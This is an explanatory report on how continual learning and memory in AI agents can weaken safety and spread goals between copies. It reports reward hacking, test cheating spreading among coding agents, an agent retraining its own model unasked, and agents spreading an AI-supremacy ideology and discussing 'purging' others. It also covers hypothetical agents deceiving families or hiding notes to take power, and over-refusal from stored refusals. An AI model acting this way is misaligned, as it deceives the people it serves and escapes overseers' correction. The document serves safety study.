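### What adapts in late 2026

Most adaptation in current products happens in text, because notes avoid all of these problems with weights. Claude Code combines instruction files that people write with notes that the agent writes from their corrections. In Anthropic's service for companies that build agents, several agents can share one memory. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company and Anthropic customer, reports that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97 per cent. The figure comes from a product announcement, with no account of how Rakuten measured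 it, but it helps explain why companies want memory.

A newer function extends this memory without any user taking part. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then uses them to reorganise the agents' memory. Developers can review the changes first or let the process apply them automatically. Anthropic launched it as a research preview in May 2026. Condensing many sessions into one lesson makes that lesson harder to trace, and deleting the session that started a bad habit may no longer remove the habit.

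Some agents also rewrite their own instructions. Claude Code can check its instruction files for outdated or conflicting passages and propose edits, but it changes nothing until the user agrees. Nous Research's open-source *Hermes Agent* goes further by writing "skills", reusable procedures for later tasks, and revising them as it uses them. It also periodically prompts itself to save what it has learned. It runs on a rented server costing five dollars, so people can operate an adapting agent without the resources of an AI company.

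Cursor retrains its models on user behaviour far more often than developers usually retrain theirs. When Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described its Tab model, the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

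By March 2026, Cursor was repeatedly retraining Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands as an agent, on data from its use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours, at which pace 50 updates would take less than eleven days. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison with the earlier model, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

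Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor did not intend. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. Later it began asking users clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. These are cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Engineers saw through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. They could do this because they controlled r and f, and every update went through the company's process before reaching users.

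Such a system would not count as self-evolving under the definition in Jiang's *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026). That definition requires the learning loop to run without human intervention once it has started, and the agent to supply at least part of the loop itself by choosing its goals, judging its results or writing its updates. Composer's goals and feedback come from users. The distinction is useful for control because the more of the loop the agent supplies, the less people decide what it learns.

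An agent can also take over the updating without anyone having planned it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), from the security company Irregular, describes a test of a coding agent that ran on the same open-weight model as the application it maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain English into an invented query language, but it scored 0 per cent. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent identified the model as the cause, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service, which replaced the model behind both the application and every later copy of the agent.

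The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment, so retraining was a possible repair and arguably a sensible one. Agents proposed training less often when an easier fix was available in the application, and they sometimes failed to complete the update. Still, a routine repair request was enough to lead to a change in weights in Irregular's experiment, whereas the theatre's agent changed its weights only because its supplier ran a training process.

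None of these products changes its weights during a conversation. Knoche wrote in early 2026 that no frontier model could do this, and no company appears to have released a general-purpose model since then that does. NeuralOS, the screen-drawing program whose developers kept uploading new weights, was a small demonstration. Google's Titans design comes closer in principle. It has a small memory module that adjusts its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Its largest published test used 760 million weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models have.

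### Whether text memory will be enough

Researchers disagree about whether agents can learn a job through text alone. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) argues that agents should learn from experience mainly by updating the text they read rather than their weights. Letta sells memory systems for agents, so it has a stake in this view, but others with no such product hold similar views. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that continuing to scale up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Knoche illustrates this side of the argument by noting that engineers built aeroplanes without working out how to flap wings. A model that can take in several books' worth of text at once and has good retrieval may not need to learn as people do.

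The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, and in 2025 called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sided with him. Knoche gives the technical argument for their position, which is that a model learning from text in front of it probably recombines existing concepts, while a change in its weights could create new ones. The theatre's agent can easily record that the website's dates put the day first, but it is much less clear that it could describe an experienced programmer's sense of which edits will cause trouble, or use such a description if it had one.

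The most interesting evidence for updating weights comes from Hope, an experimental successor to Titans whose layers update at different speeds. Google's researchers had models learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other. With ordinary learning from text, a model lost much of the first language after learning the second. A version with three levels of updating weights did nearly as well as it did when learning one language alone. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler solution, such as keeping the material on each language in a separate file and loading only the one needed.

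Current text memory has a clear weakness, though. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests agents on series of tasks with a hidden common structure, such as the layout of a large program or an opponent's strategy in a game. An agent can work out the structure only if it remembers earlier tasks. The benchmark subtracts what an agent could already do, to isolate what it learned. Agents often concluded too much from what they had just observed, the same mistake the theatre agent made with the payment tests. This is a weakness of today's memory systems more than of text itself, because an agent that draws hasty lessons would also draw them when updating its weights, where they would be harder to find.

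Text already works for storing facts, local conventions and known fixes. It is plausible that deeper skills need new weights, but the experiments supporting this used small models. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* predicts that systems will keep some memories in text and move others into weights where that is more efficient. Such a system would be harder to correct than one that only stores text, because a fault could come from any of its parts. Liu warned that when something goes wrong in a model that combines several learning systems, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes".

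## How ordinary learning can weaken safe behaviour

An update can make an agent better at its job, as its designers intended, and also make it more likely to do harm, even without an attacker or poisoned data. When researchers have let agents learn from ordinary work and then tested them on requests they should refuse, the agents have generally refused fewer than before.

### A coding agent that learned from its own work

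The largest drop was in a coding agent whose weights never changed. Shao and colleagues built it from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model for programming, and SE-Agent, software that condenses past attempts into written strategies. The agent spent three rounds on 50 programming problems from a standard benchmark and saved what it had learned. The researchers then asked it for 160 pieces of malicious code, including viruses, spyware and ransomware, first without the saved material and then with it. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged the answers.

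Without its memory, the agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4 per cent) and carried out one successful attack (0.6 per cent). With the memory of what it had learned from its work, it refused 87 requests (54.4 per cent) and carried out 33 successful attacks (20.6 per cent). In the other 40 cases, it wrote something that fell short of a successful attack, such as incomplete code.

The two tests differed in their prompts as well as in the agent's memory. The first prompt only called the agent a helpful coding assistant. The second was longer and also encouraged the agent to use lessons from earlier successes to complete the current task. The agent might have refused less because of what the lessons contained, because of that encouragement, or because the long input distracted it from the harmful request.

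### Agents that learned only from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated the effect of the memories' content from the effect of the input's length. They studied agents that browse the web and agents that plan chores in a simulated home, using seven models with fixed weights. Some agents used Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks. Others used ReasoningBank, which adds lessons after every task, whether the agent succeeded or failed. At each step, the software retrieved three relevant memories and added them to the model's input.

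All the memories came from harmless tasks. For the fixed memory, the web agents learned from 812 tasks on realistic websites, such as shops and forums, and the household agents learned from 269 chores. The researchers then measured attack success on three separate sets of harmful tasks, which contained 100 browser tasks from a benchmark called BrowserART, 657 other web tasks, and 269 hazardous household instructions.

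With the fixed memory, attack success on BrowserART rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose for every model on every test, 21 comparisons in all. The increases ranged from less than two percentage points for Qwen3-8B on the other web test to 14 points for two of the Qwen models on BrowserART. Claude's increase amounts to six tasks out of 100, which on its own could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for 21 increases, although the comparisons are not independent because the models faced the same tasks.

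Learning made an existing weakness in these agents worse. GPT-4o carried out more than a third of the harmful browser tasks even before it had learned anything.

When the memory kept growing during use, attack success rose sharply early on and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In the longest run, more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, it rose only slightly, from about 52 to just over 55 per cent, but showed no sign of coming back down. Household agents were also less safe when they retrieved seven or nine memories at a time than when they retrieved one or three, although every memory was harmless by itself.

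### Ruling out the length of the input

Language models often do worse when their input gets longer, whatever the extra text contains. To check whether length explained the weaker safety, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and had GPT-4o lengthen the agent's standing instructions by the average amount of text the memories had added. They then ran the safety tests again. If length were the cause, this length-matched control should have weakened safety as much as the memories did.

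It did very little damage. The table shows attack success on BrowserART in per cent. The figures with memories differ slightly from those above because they come from agents with a growing memory.

| Model | Without memories | With memories | Padded to the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
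| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

On average, the memories raised attack success by 12.2 percentage points, and the padding raised it by 1.4. In the household test, the memories raised it by about 6.5 points, while the padding slightly lowered it.

The padding may have made the agents more careful, however, because GPT-4o lengthened the instructions with clarifications and constraints and kept their safety requirements. Claude's attack success rate in the household test was 30.1 per cent with the original prompt and 26.8 per cent with the padded one. Irrelevant filler would have made a cleaner comparison. Even so, the padding would need a strong protective effect to explain the whole gap on BrowserART.

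The researchers also looked inside three of the Qwen models, using a measure that combines two quantities:

influence of a piece of text = attention the model gives it × sensitivity of the model's error to that attention

In Qwen3-32B, the influence of the memories stayed high through the layers, while that of the padding faded in the later ones. So the memories did shape the answers, but this measure doesn't show whether they made the answers worse.

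### Lessons in how to act

For example, one prompt in the household test asks the agent to pour water on an alarm clock and switch it on. The three memories that come with it contain advice to focus on the objects the task needs, to find an object before using it, and not to worry about unnecessary steps if the main ones are right. This advice is useful for turning on a desk lamp, but it wouldn't help an agent recognise that it shouldn't carry out the alarm clock task.

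Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent's stored experience is mostly about how to continue and finish a task, and seldom about when to hold back. Three paid annotators examined the cases where adding memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and assigned each a main cause. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, half the cases came from general procedures that the agent applied where it should have refused. Another 45 per cent came from memories of specific actions that were fine in their original setting but dangerous in the new one, as lighting a flame can be. In the remaining 5 per cent, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly.

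Formatting mattered more in the household test, where it accounted for 18 to 39 per cent of the cases, depending on the model. If an agent avoided harm only because it couldn't produce a valid plan, then memory made it more competent rather than less cautious, and revealed that it had lacked caution from the start. The danger to the household is the same, but developers could not remove it just by restoring the agent's earlier attitude.

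The main explanation is that ordinary work produces a one-sided record. An assistant that handles a thousand invoices, bookings and bug reports collects many examples of doing what someone asked and hardly any of declining. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so this record would probably push them towards acting. Shao and colleagues also hypothesise that safety training may be too shallow to survive much change, and that agents may trust their own past too readily.

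### What happens when the memory contains refusals

If the problem is a lack of examples of refusing, an obvious solution is to store some. Zhao and colleagues let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks mixed in with harmless ones, and controlled what the agents stored about the harmful tasks. They compared memories that held only refusals, only harmful tasks that the agent had completed, or both.

In the web tests with GPT-4o, remembering completed harmful tasks made attacks increasingly successful. Stored refusals prevented much of this increase, even when the memory also contained completed harmful tasks. But agents that remembered refusing also completed fewer harmless tasks, because they had begun to refuse requests they should have carried out.

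Suppose an AI office assistant once refused to delete files that an employee wanted to hide from investigators. When a colleague later asks it to clear out some old drafts, the assistant may retrieve the earlier refusal because both requests involve deleting files. A short note of that refusal shows what the assistant did, but may leave out the circumstances that make the two cases different.

The acceptable level of over-refusal depends on how often people make harmful requests and how bad the results would be. If an assistant receives 1,000 requests a week, of which five are harmful, cutting the share of harmful requests that succeed from 50 to 37 per cent would prevent about 0.65 harmful actions a week. If the same memories made it refuse 3 per cent of the harmless requests, it would also leave about 30 ordinary jobs undone. That would not be worth it to prevent a rude email, but a bank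 might well accept it to prevent a fraudulent transfer.

However, the company would hear about the 30 undone jobs every week, but might never learn of the harm it had avoided. An update rule that rewards completed tasks likewise registers the undone jobs but not the avoided harm, so it will tend to discard the memories that make the agent refuse.

### Agents that learned to please

An agent can also treat people badly when they ask for nothing harmful. For example, the customer service agent began offering unrequested refunds because it had learned reward hacking from its memory.

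Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, they gave the agent six records of earlier conversations, three successful and three unsuccessful, and the past success rate of each action it could take, followed by a new request. A model and a human judged whether the memory had led the agent to make an inappropriate decision.

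The models made such decisions in 71.8 per cent of cases on average with the memory, and in none without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the least, but it still made such decisions in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one case, the user had a gunshot wound, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing because reassurance had received good ratings before.

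However, the researchers wrote these memories themselves, and the prompts encouraged the same behaviour. The customer service prompt named the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment shows that models readily pursue a bad target when given a skewed record, but it didn't measure how often an agent at work would build up such a record.

A simulation addressed that question more directly by having a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, play both the customers and the service agent for 100 rounds. The agent built up its memory from scratch, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The researchers found in the logs that, shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It favoured refunds from then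 on.

There were only ten test requests, so each one counts for ten percentage points and the exact size of the drop means little. It is also unclear how the simulated customers gave their ratings. The paper's customer service prompts appear next to scoring instructions for a buyer who gives high marks only to a salesperson who lies about the product. If the refund simulation used similar instructions, its feedback rewarded misconduct from the start.

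Sudden change is still a concern, because a single highly rated mistake can be enough to change an agent that learns from memory. Such an agent could pass a check and behave quite differently two days later. The refusal rate might not show the change either, since nobody in these cases asked for anything the agent should have refused.

### Harm from better workflows and reused tools

Changing a system's workflow can make it less safe, even when no memories are added. Shao and colleagues used the workflow optimiser AFlow to improve a coding system built on Qwen2.5-72B. The system initially generated one answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless programming problems, the best workflow generated three answers and chose among them. On the same 160 requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and attack success rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

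The step that chose between answers in the new workflow favoured detailed ones, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless imitation. Nothing about the workflow looked dangerous, but in one case it selected code that contacted an attacker's server rather than code that only printed a message.

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. If each answer has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the system refuses only when all three answers are refusals, then

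chance of refusing = 0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048

or about 5 per cent, close to the measured figure. Three answers to the same request are not really independent, so the match is partly coincidence. The calculation does show why a harmless-looking rule such as "try three times and keep the fullest answer" is hard on refusals.

The results for tools are less clearly an effect of learning. The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive. The second was similar but contained a risk, such as an archive designed to overwrite files outside its folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. The tool was faulty in slightly more than half of these failures,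 and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

These figures don't show how often the agents would have failed if they had written a new tool each time, so they can't establish that reuse made failure more likely. But reuse does give an old mistake more chances to cause harm. One agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in the patients' ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify them.

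Agents were even worse at rejecting tools that other people had written. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. Of the 371 samples, the best model refused 27 and GPT-4o refused one. The agents had this weakness before they learned anything, but it matters more for an agent that collects tools as it works, because it will keep any malicious tools it fails to reject.

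### When training removes refusals

Learning that changes a model's weights produced the same pattern, though mostly in small models. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model they checked was less safe after training when tested on harmful requests. They also ran the method themselves for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each, testing them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually.

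This happened even when the problems the model set itself contained nothing openly harmful. The reward was for writing correct programs and did not cover refusing to write dangerous ones, so training did nothing to preserve refusals. Some of the models had not been through post-training and had less safe behaviour to lose than a finished product, which makes it difficult to predict how much a product would lose.

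One AI agent built to operate a computer trained itself by practising the steps where it had recently failed. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites. Its safety declined in most of the risk categories that the researchers tested.

The people responsible for a system may not know that training has taken place. Irregular's coding agent retrained the model it ran on during a routine repair. Irregular also showed that such retraining removed a refusal the model had previously learned, which affected the application, the coding agent and anything else that ran on the same model. In another test, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source.

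The agent could retrain the model only because Irregular had given it the means, so the experiment shows that this can happen, not how often it does. The result is troubling because retraining might also fix the wrong answers that users had complained about. Someone who tested only those answers would have no reason to check whether the model still refused what it should.

### Whether newer models have the same problem

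Shao and colleagues did much of their work on models from 2024 and 2025. Several of the same researchers later studied newer models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking from memory and unsafe reuse of tools both persisted at levels too high to ignore, and that reminding agents about safety gave only superficial protection. The paper's wider assessment included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

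Liu and colleagues also followed agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They tentatively concluded that reading and absorbing other agents' posts did not make these agents less safe. One possible reason is that conversation gives an agent fewer examples of finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, though their result doesn't test that.

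The experiments by Zhao and colleagues are more valuable as a replication because a different team ran them with different memory software and different tests. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were recent at the time. Claude started out the safest on BrowserART and still became less safe, so strong initial safety training seems to lower the risk without removing the effect. All of these models are older than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect, or its absence, may not carry over.

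### From benchmarks to products

It would also be a mistake to read a benchmark's attack success rate as the chance that a product will harm someone. For a product, the expected number of harmful actions is roughly

requests × share that are harmful × attack success rate × share that other safeguards miss

Benchmarks like BrowserART measure only the third of these quantities. Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and its permission checks and filters stop nine harmful actions in ten. About 0.37 harmful actions get through at an attack success rate of 37 per cent, and about 0.5 at 50 per cent. This increase of about a third matches the increase on the benchmark, but only because the example holds the other quantities constant, and in practice they may change. An agent that has learned to skip checks could also weaken the other safeguards, and people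 who trust it more after months of good work may give it riskier jobs.

Memory in products also differs from memory in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues retrieved three memories at every step, and Shao and colleagues placed bug-fixing strategies before requests for malware. A commercial agent may mix notes from many kinds of work, limit how many it loads, or let users edit them, which could weaken the effect. But the longest of these runs lasted a little over 800 steps, and a busy agent could exceed that within days, with some users trying to mislead it.

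Results from one kind of work may not transfer to another, either. Jiang notes that researchers design and test each self-improvement method in a single setting, such as web browsing or robot control, and have not verified that it is useful elsewhere. Likewise, dangers found in one setting may not appear in another. Jiang also calls for comparisons between a self-improving system and one that gets the same resources without improving itself. In safety research, the length-matched control is a step towards such comparisons, but few of the other experiments had a similar control.

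Developers could measure the effect fairly directly in their own products by sending the same harmful requests through a new account and through sealed copies of accounts with months of memory, leaving the usual filters and permission checks on. They would need the users' consent, because those memories contain details of people's work and lives, and they would have to repeat the test as the memories grew.

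## How goals can change in use and spread between copies

An agent that refuses less than it used to is less safe, but it still works on whatever its users ask for. If its aims changed, it would work towards something nobody had asked for. An aim here is a result that a system keeps pursuing in different situations, trying another way if one is blocked. A habit is narrower and tends to stop when the circumstances that prompt it change. Researchers can observe a system's behaviour but have to infer its aims, and they have much better evidence of changed behaviour than of changed aims.

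*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways an agent's aims could change after release. The agent's work could train it to have new aims, it could revise its values by reflecting on them, or it could pick up aims from other copies of itself.

### Training by the job

Before release, developers can remove exercises that reward dishonesty and add examples of good conduct, but an agent that learns at work learns from whatever the work involves. The essay compares such agents to staff who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about their time, and to salespeople, who often get better at manipulating customers.

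Suppose a gym uses an agent to answer members who want to cancel, and gives it one point for each member who stays. Ten per cent stay when the agent states the notice period clearly, but 14 per cent stay when it is vague, because some of them miss the deadline. Vague answers earn more points on average, so training makes them more common. A developer preparing training data would probably have removed those conversations, but the update uses only the points.

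In a 2026 experiment that the essay cites, Wang and colleagues used a questionable reward to train an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had done it. Cursor's Composer also learned unwanted behaviour in use, but the behaviour stopped when engineers changed the reward, which suggests it was a habit rather than an aim.

The gym agent would acquire a new aim only if it generalised from "be vague about this deadline" to something like "keep customers, whatever they want". Nobody can yet predict when a model will do that. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, and according to the essay this has many unexpected triggers. The essay also suggests that tasks lasting for weeks might push agents towards planning around long-term outcomes, though this is conjecture. Moving the gym agent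 to a public library, where nobody rewards it for keeping members, would be one way to test what it had learned. If it were still vague about how to close an account, it would have learned more than a way to earn rewards.

### Reflection that leaves a note

An agent might also change its goals by reasoning about them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines the title term as an agent "learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases" of simpler and broader ones. His example is utilitarianism. People begin with many moral intuitions, about keeping promises or helping friends, and some come to treat them all as ways of maximising welfare. The new rule covers cases the old intuitions didn't, but it can also overturn those intuitions. Such reasoning has led people to care about animals, and an extreme version would imply that everyone should be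 killed to end suffering. Ngo considers value systematization the most plausible way for a very capable AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give it a reason to seize power.

Suppose a care home uses an AI agent to answer relatives' questions and instructs it to be honest and to avoid causing distress. These instructions conflict whenever there is bad news. After dozens of such cases, the agent writes in its memory: "Both rules exist to protect families' wellbeing. When they conflict, give the answer that protects it best." A month later, a daughter asks whether her father has fallen again, and the agent replies that he has had a comfortable week. A manager checking the memory might well have approved the note because it sounds kind.

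*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that useful agents will tend to reflect in this way. Working out how to reach a goal often involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, and an agent that can ask this could also ask it about its main instructions. Conflicts between values can trigger this reflection, as can unforeseen situations in which the agent has to work out what people would want.

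A discovery can also change the concepts behind a value. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that being the same person over time is nothing more than psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care a great deal about one's own future while indifferent to other people's.

Developers sometimes encourage reflection, too. Anthropic's constitution sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have and expresses the hope that Claude will endorse them after careful thought. An agent with memory can keep whatever it concludes and pass it on to any copies that share the memory.

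The argument has gaps, and according to the essay, several researchers disagree about what would trigger the process. An agent could settle each conflict by following whichever consideration seems stronger, as people mostly do. It could also state a principle without living by it, like the many professed utilitarians who still put their own children first. Likewise, the care home's note might have no effect, or affect only the conversations in which the software retrieves it. So far, the case for this route rests mainly on comparisons with human philosophers, and there is no recorded instance of a deployed agent whose stored reflections replaced its values.

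### Mallen's argument about spread

Copies of an agent can already share instruction files and memories, and goals can also spread through public text. The writer Adele Lopez has described "spiral personas", chatbot characters that relied on people to copy them. They encouraged their users to post prompts online, which other people could then use to call up the same character.

In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2025, Alex Mallen argued that long-term memory would favour long-term aims that depend on influence, many of which are dangerous. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by copying. An agent with such an aim has a reason to influence later copies, because copies with the same aim would continue its work, whereas an agent that only aims to finish today's report has no such reason. Long-term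 aims of this kind should therefore spread more than others, even if they arise rarely.

Mallen's example is an AI that objects to how its company treats AI systems. Usually it responds in a trivial way, such as replacing filler text with more pleasant words. Occasionally it leaves a note, in a memory that people can't read, urging future copies to improve AI welfare. Over time, the aim could become strong enough that some copy secretly tampers with future models' training data to gain power over the company.

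A simple calculation shows why the tendency to spread matters so much. If each copy runs for one round and then ends,

copies with the aim next round = copies now × agents each one reaches × chance that each adopts it

Suppose 100 copies have the aim and each reaches five others. If the chance of adoption is 10 per cent, 50 copies have the aim in the next round and 25 in the one after, and the aim dies out. If the chance is 30 per cent, 150 copies have it in the next round and about 5,800 after ten rounds, provided there are enough agents to reach.

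In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), Mallen argued that bad aims that arise after release could make AI models dangerous sooner than deceptive alignment would. Much research on misalignment concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a bad aim during training and conceals it until after release. Such a model has to get through nearly all its tests without revealing its aim. But if a bad aim arises only in rare situations after release, such as an unusually ambitious task, the model has nothing to conceal during testing, so a less capable model could be dangerous. Mallen considered this the most plausible way, in the near future, for an AI to end up working consistently against its developers, but judged it quite unlikely with the models of the time. Mallen had earlier called the whole risk speculative because there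 were no clear examples.

### What happened when researchers planted an aim

The most direct test is *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They gave one agent instructions to hold an idea and spread it, had another model rewrite those instructions over many generations, and kept the versions that spread best. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and they counted an agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

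Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among agents running on nearly every model. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among those running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents dropped their assigned work, wrote scripts to keep their manifesto in place and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. In one of 20 trials, an agent also sent commands to the cloud service that hosted it.

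This is the closest anyone has come to showing a goal spreading between agents, since the converted agents pursued the same goal in several ways. But the researchers had planted the goal and searched for persuasive wording. The agents' messages were also full of science-fiction language, so some of them may have been role-playing.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs, and after each meeting the software deleted their conversations but kept their files. Over as many as ten meetings, the messages often kept spreading but lost their original content. A message about AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real, and one about American dominance became a reminder that the agents ran on Linux. This fits only half of Mallen's argument, because the instruction to pass something on survived better than the aim it was supposed to serve. The most durable versions avoided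 this loss by including an instruction to copy the text word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also planted instructions to perform an action, such as advertising an invented cryptocurrency. Agents that had saved the instructions in a file that the software loads into every session's prompt passed them on in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had saved them in another file. At these rates, the instructions would keep spreading if each agent had at least two meetings in the first case, or six in the second.

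However, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Agents with tasks of their own often forgot to pass the message on. The method also failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. The researchers found no clear success on Moltbook, the real network for AI agents.

A trait can also spread without any attempt at persuasion. *Thought Virus* studied subliminal prompting, in which text with no apparent connection to a concept makes a model favour that concept. One agent prompted this way passed a bias through a whole network of six agents. The bias weakened as it spread but did not disappear.

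### How cheating spread among coding agents

Bad behaviour can spread without anyone planting an ideology. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions recorded before each one began. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Most of the experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

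Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and required the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

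When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence telling the agents in teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 (44 per cent) cheated. The table shows what happened after a cheat had appeared.

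| Situation | Cheated after exposure to a cheat (%) | Cheated without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate's cheat marked as accepted, same problem | 94 | 4 |
| New problem, same conversation, empty record | 70 | 32 |
| New problem, fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39 | 32 |
| Network of 256 agents, nothing marked as accepted | 44 | 2 |

The last row compares agents that had at least one cheating neighbour with the rest. Vaid built 12 such networks, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and let every agent see the previous work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a single cheater doesn't always make cheating spread. Seeing others fail also contributed to cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents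 cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

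The agents seem to have learned from an accepted cheat both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid also looked in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the internal pattern it shows when someone tells it that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0, for working alone, to 1, for explicit permission, the pattern scored 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label.

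Vaid's experiments provide strong evidence that agents copy behaviour, but they don't show that the agents' aims changed. An agent that cheats because cheating seems to be allowed may still have its original aim of getting its work accepted. The cheating carried over to a new problem within one conversation, but it largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only notes. Vaid leaves open whether it would last if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or training data. That seems a real possibility with a process like Cursor's, because users would have approved the cheating code.

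The same caution applies to the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, in which bad behaviour seemed to spread through a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### The disputed case of Grok

Mallen's real-world example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company temporarily took the chatbot offline and apologised.

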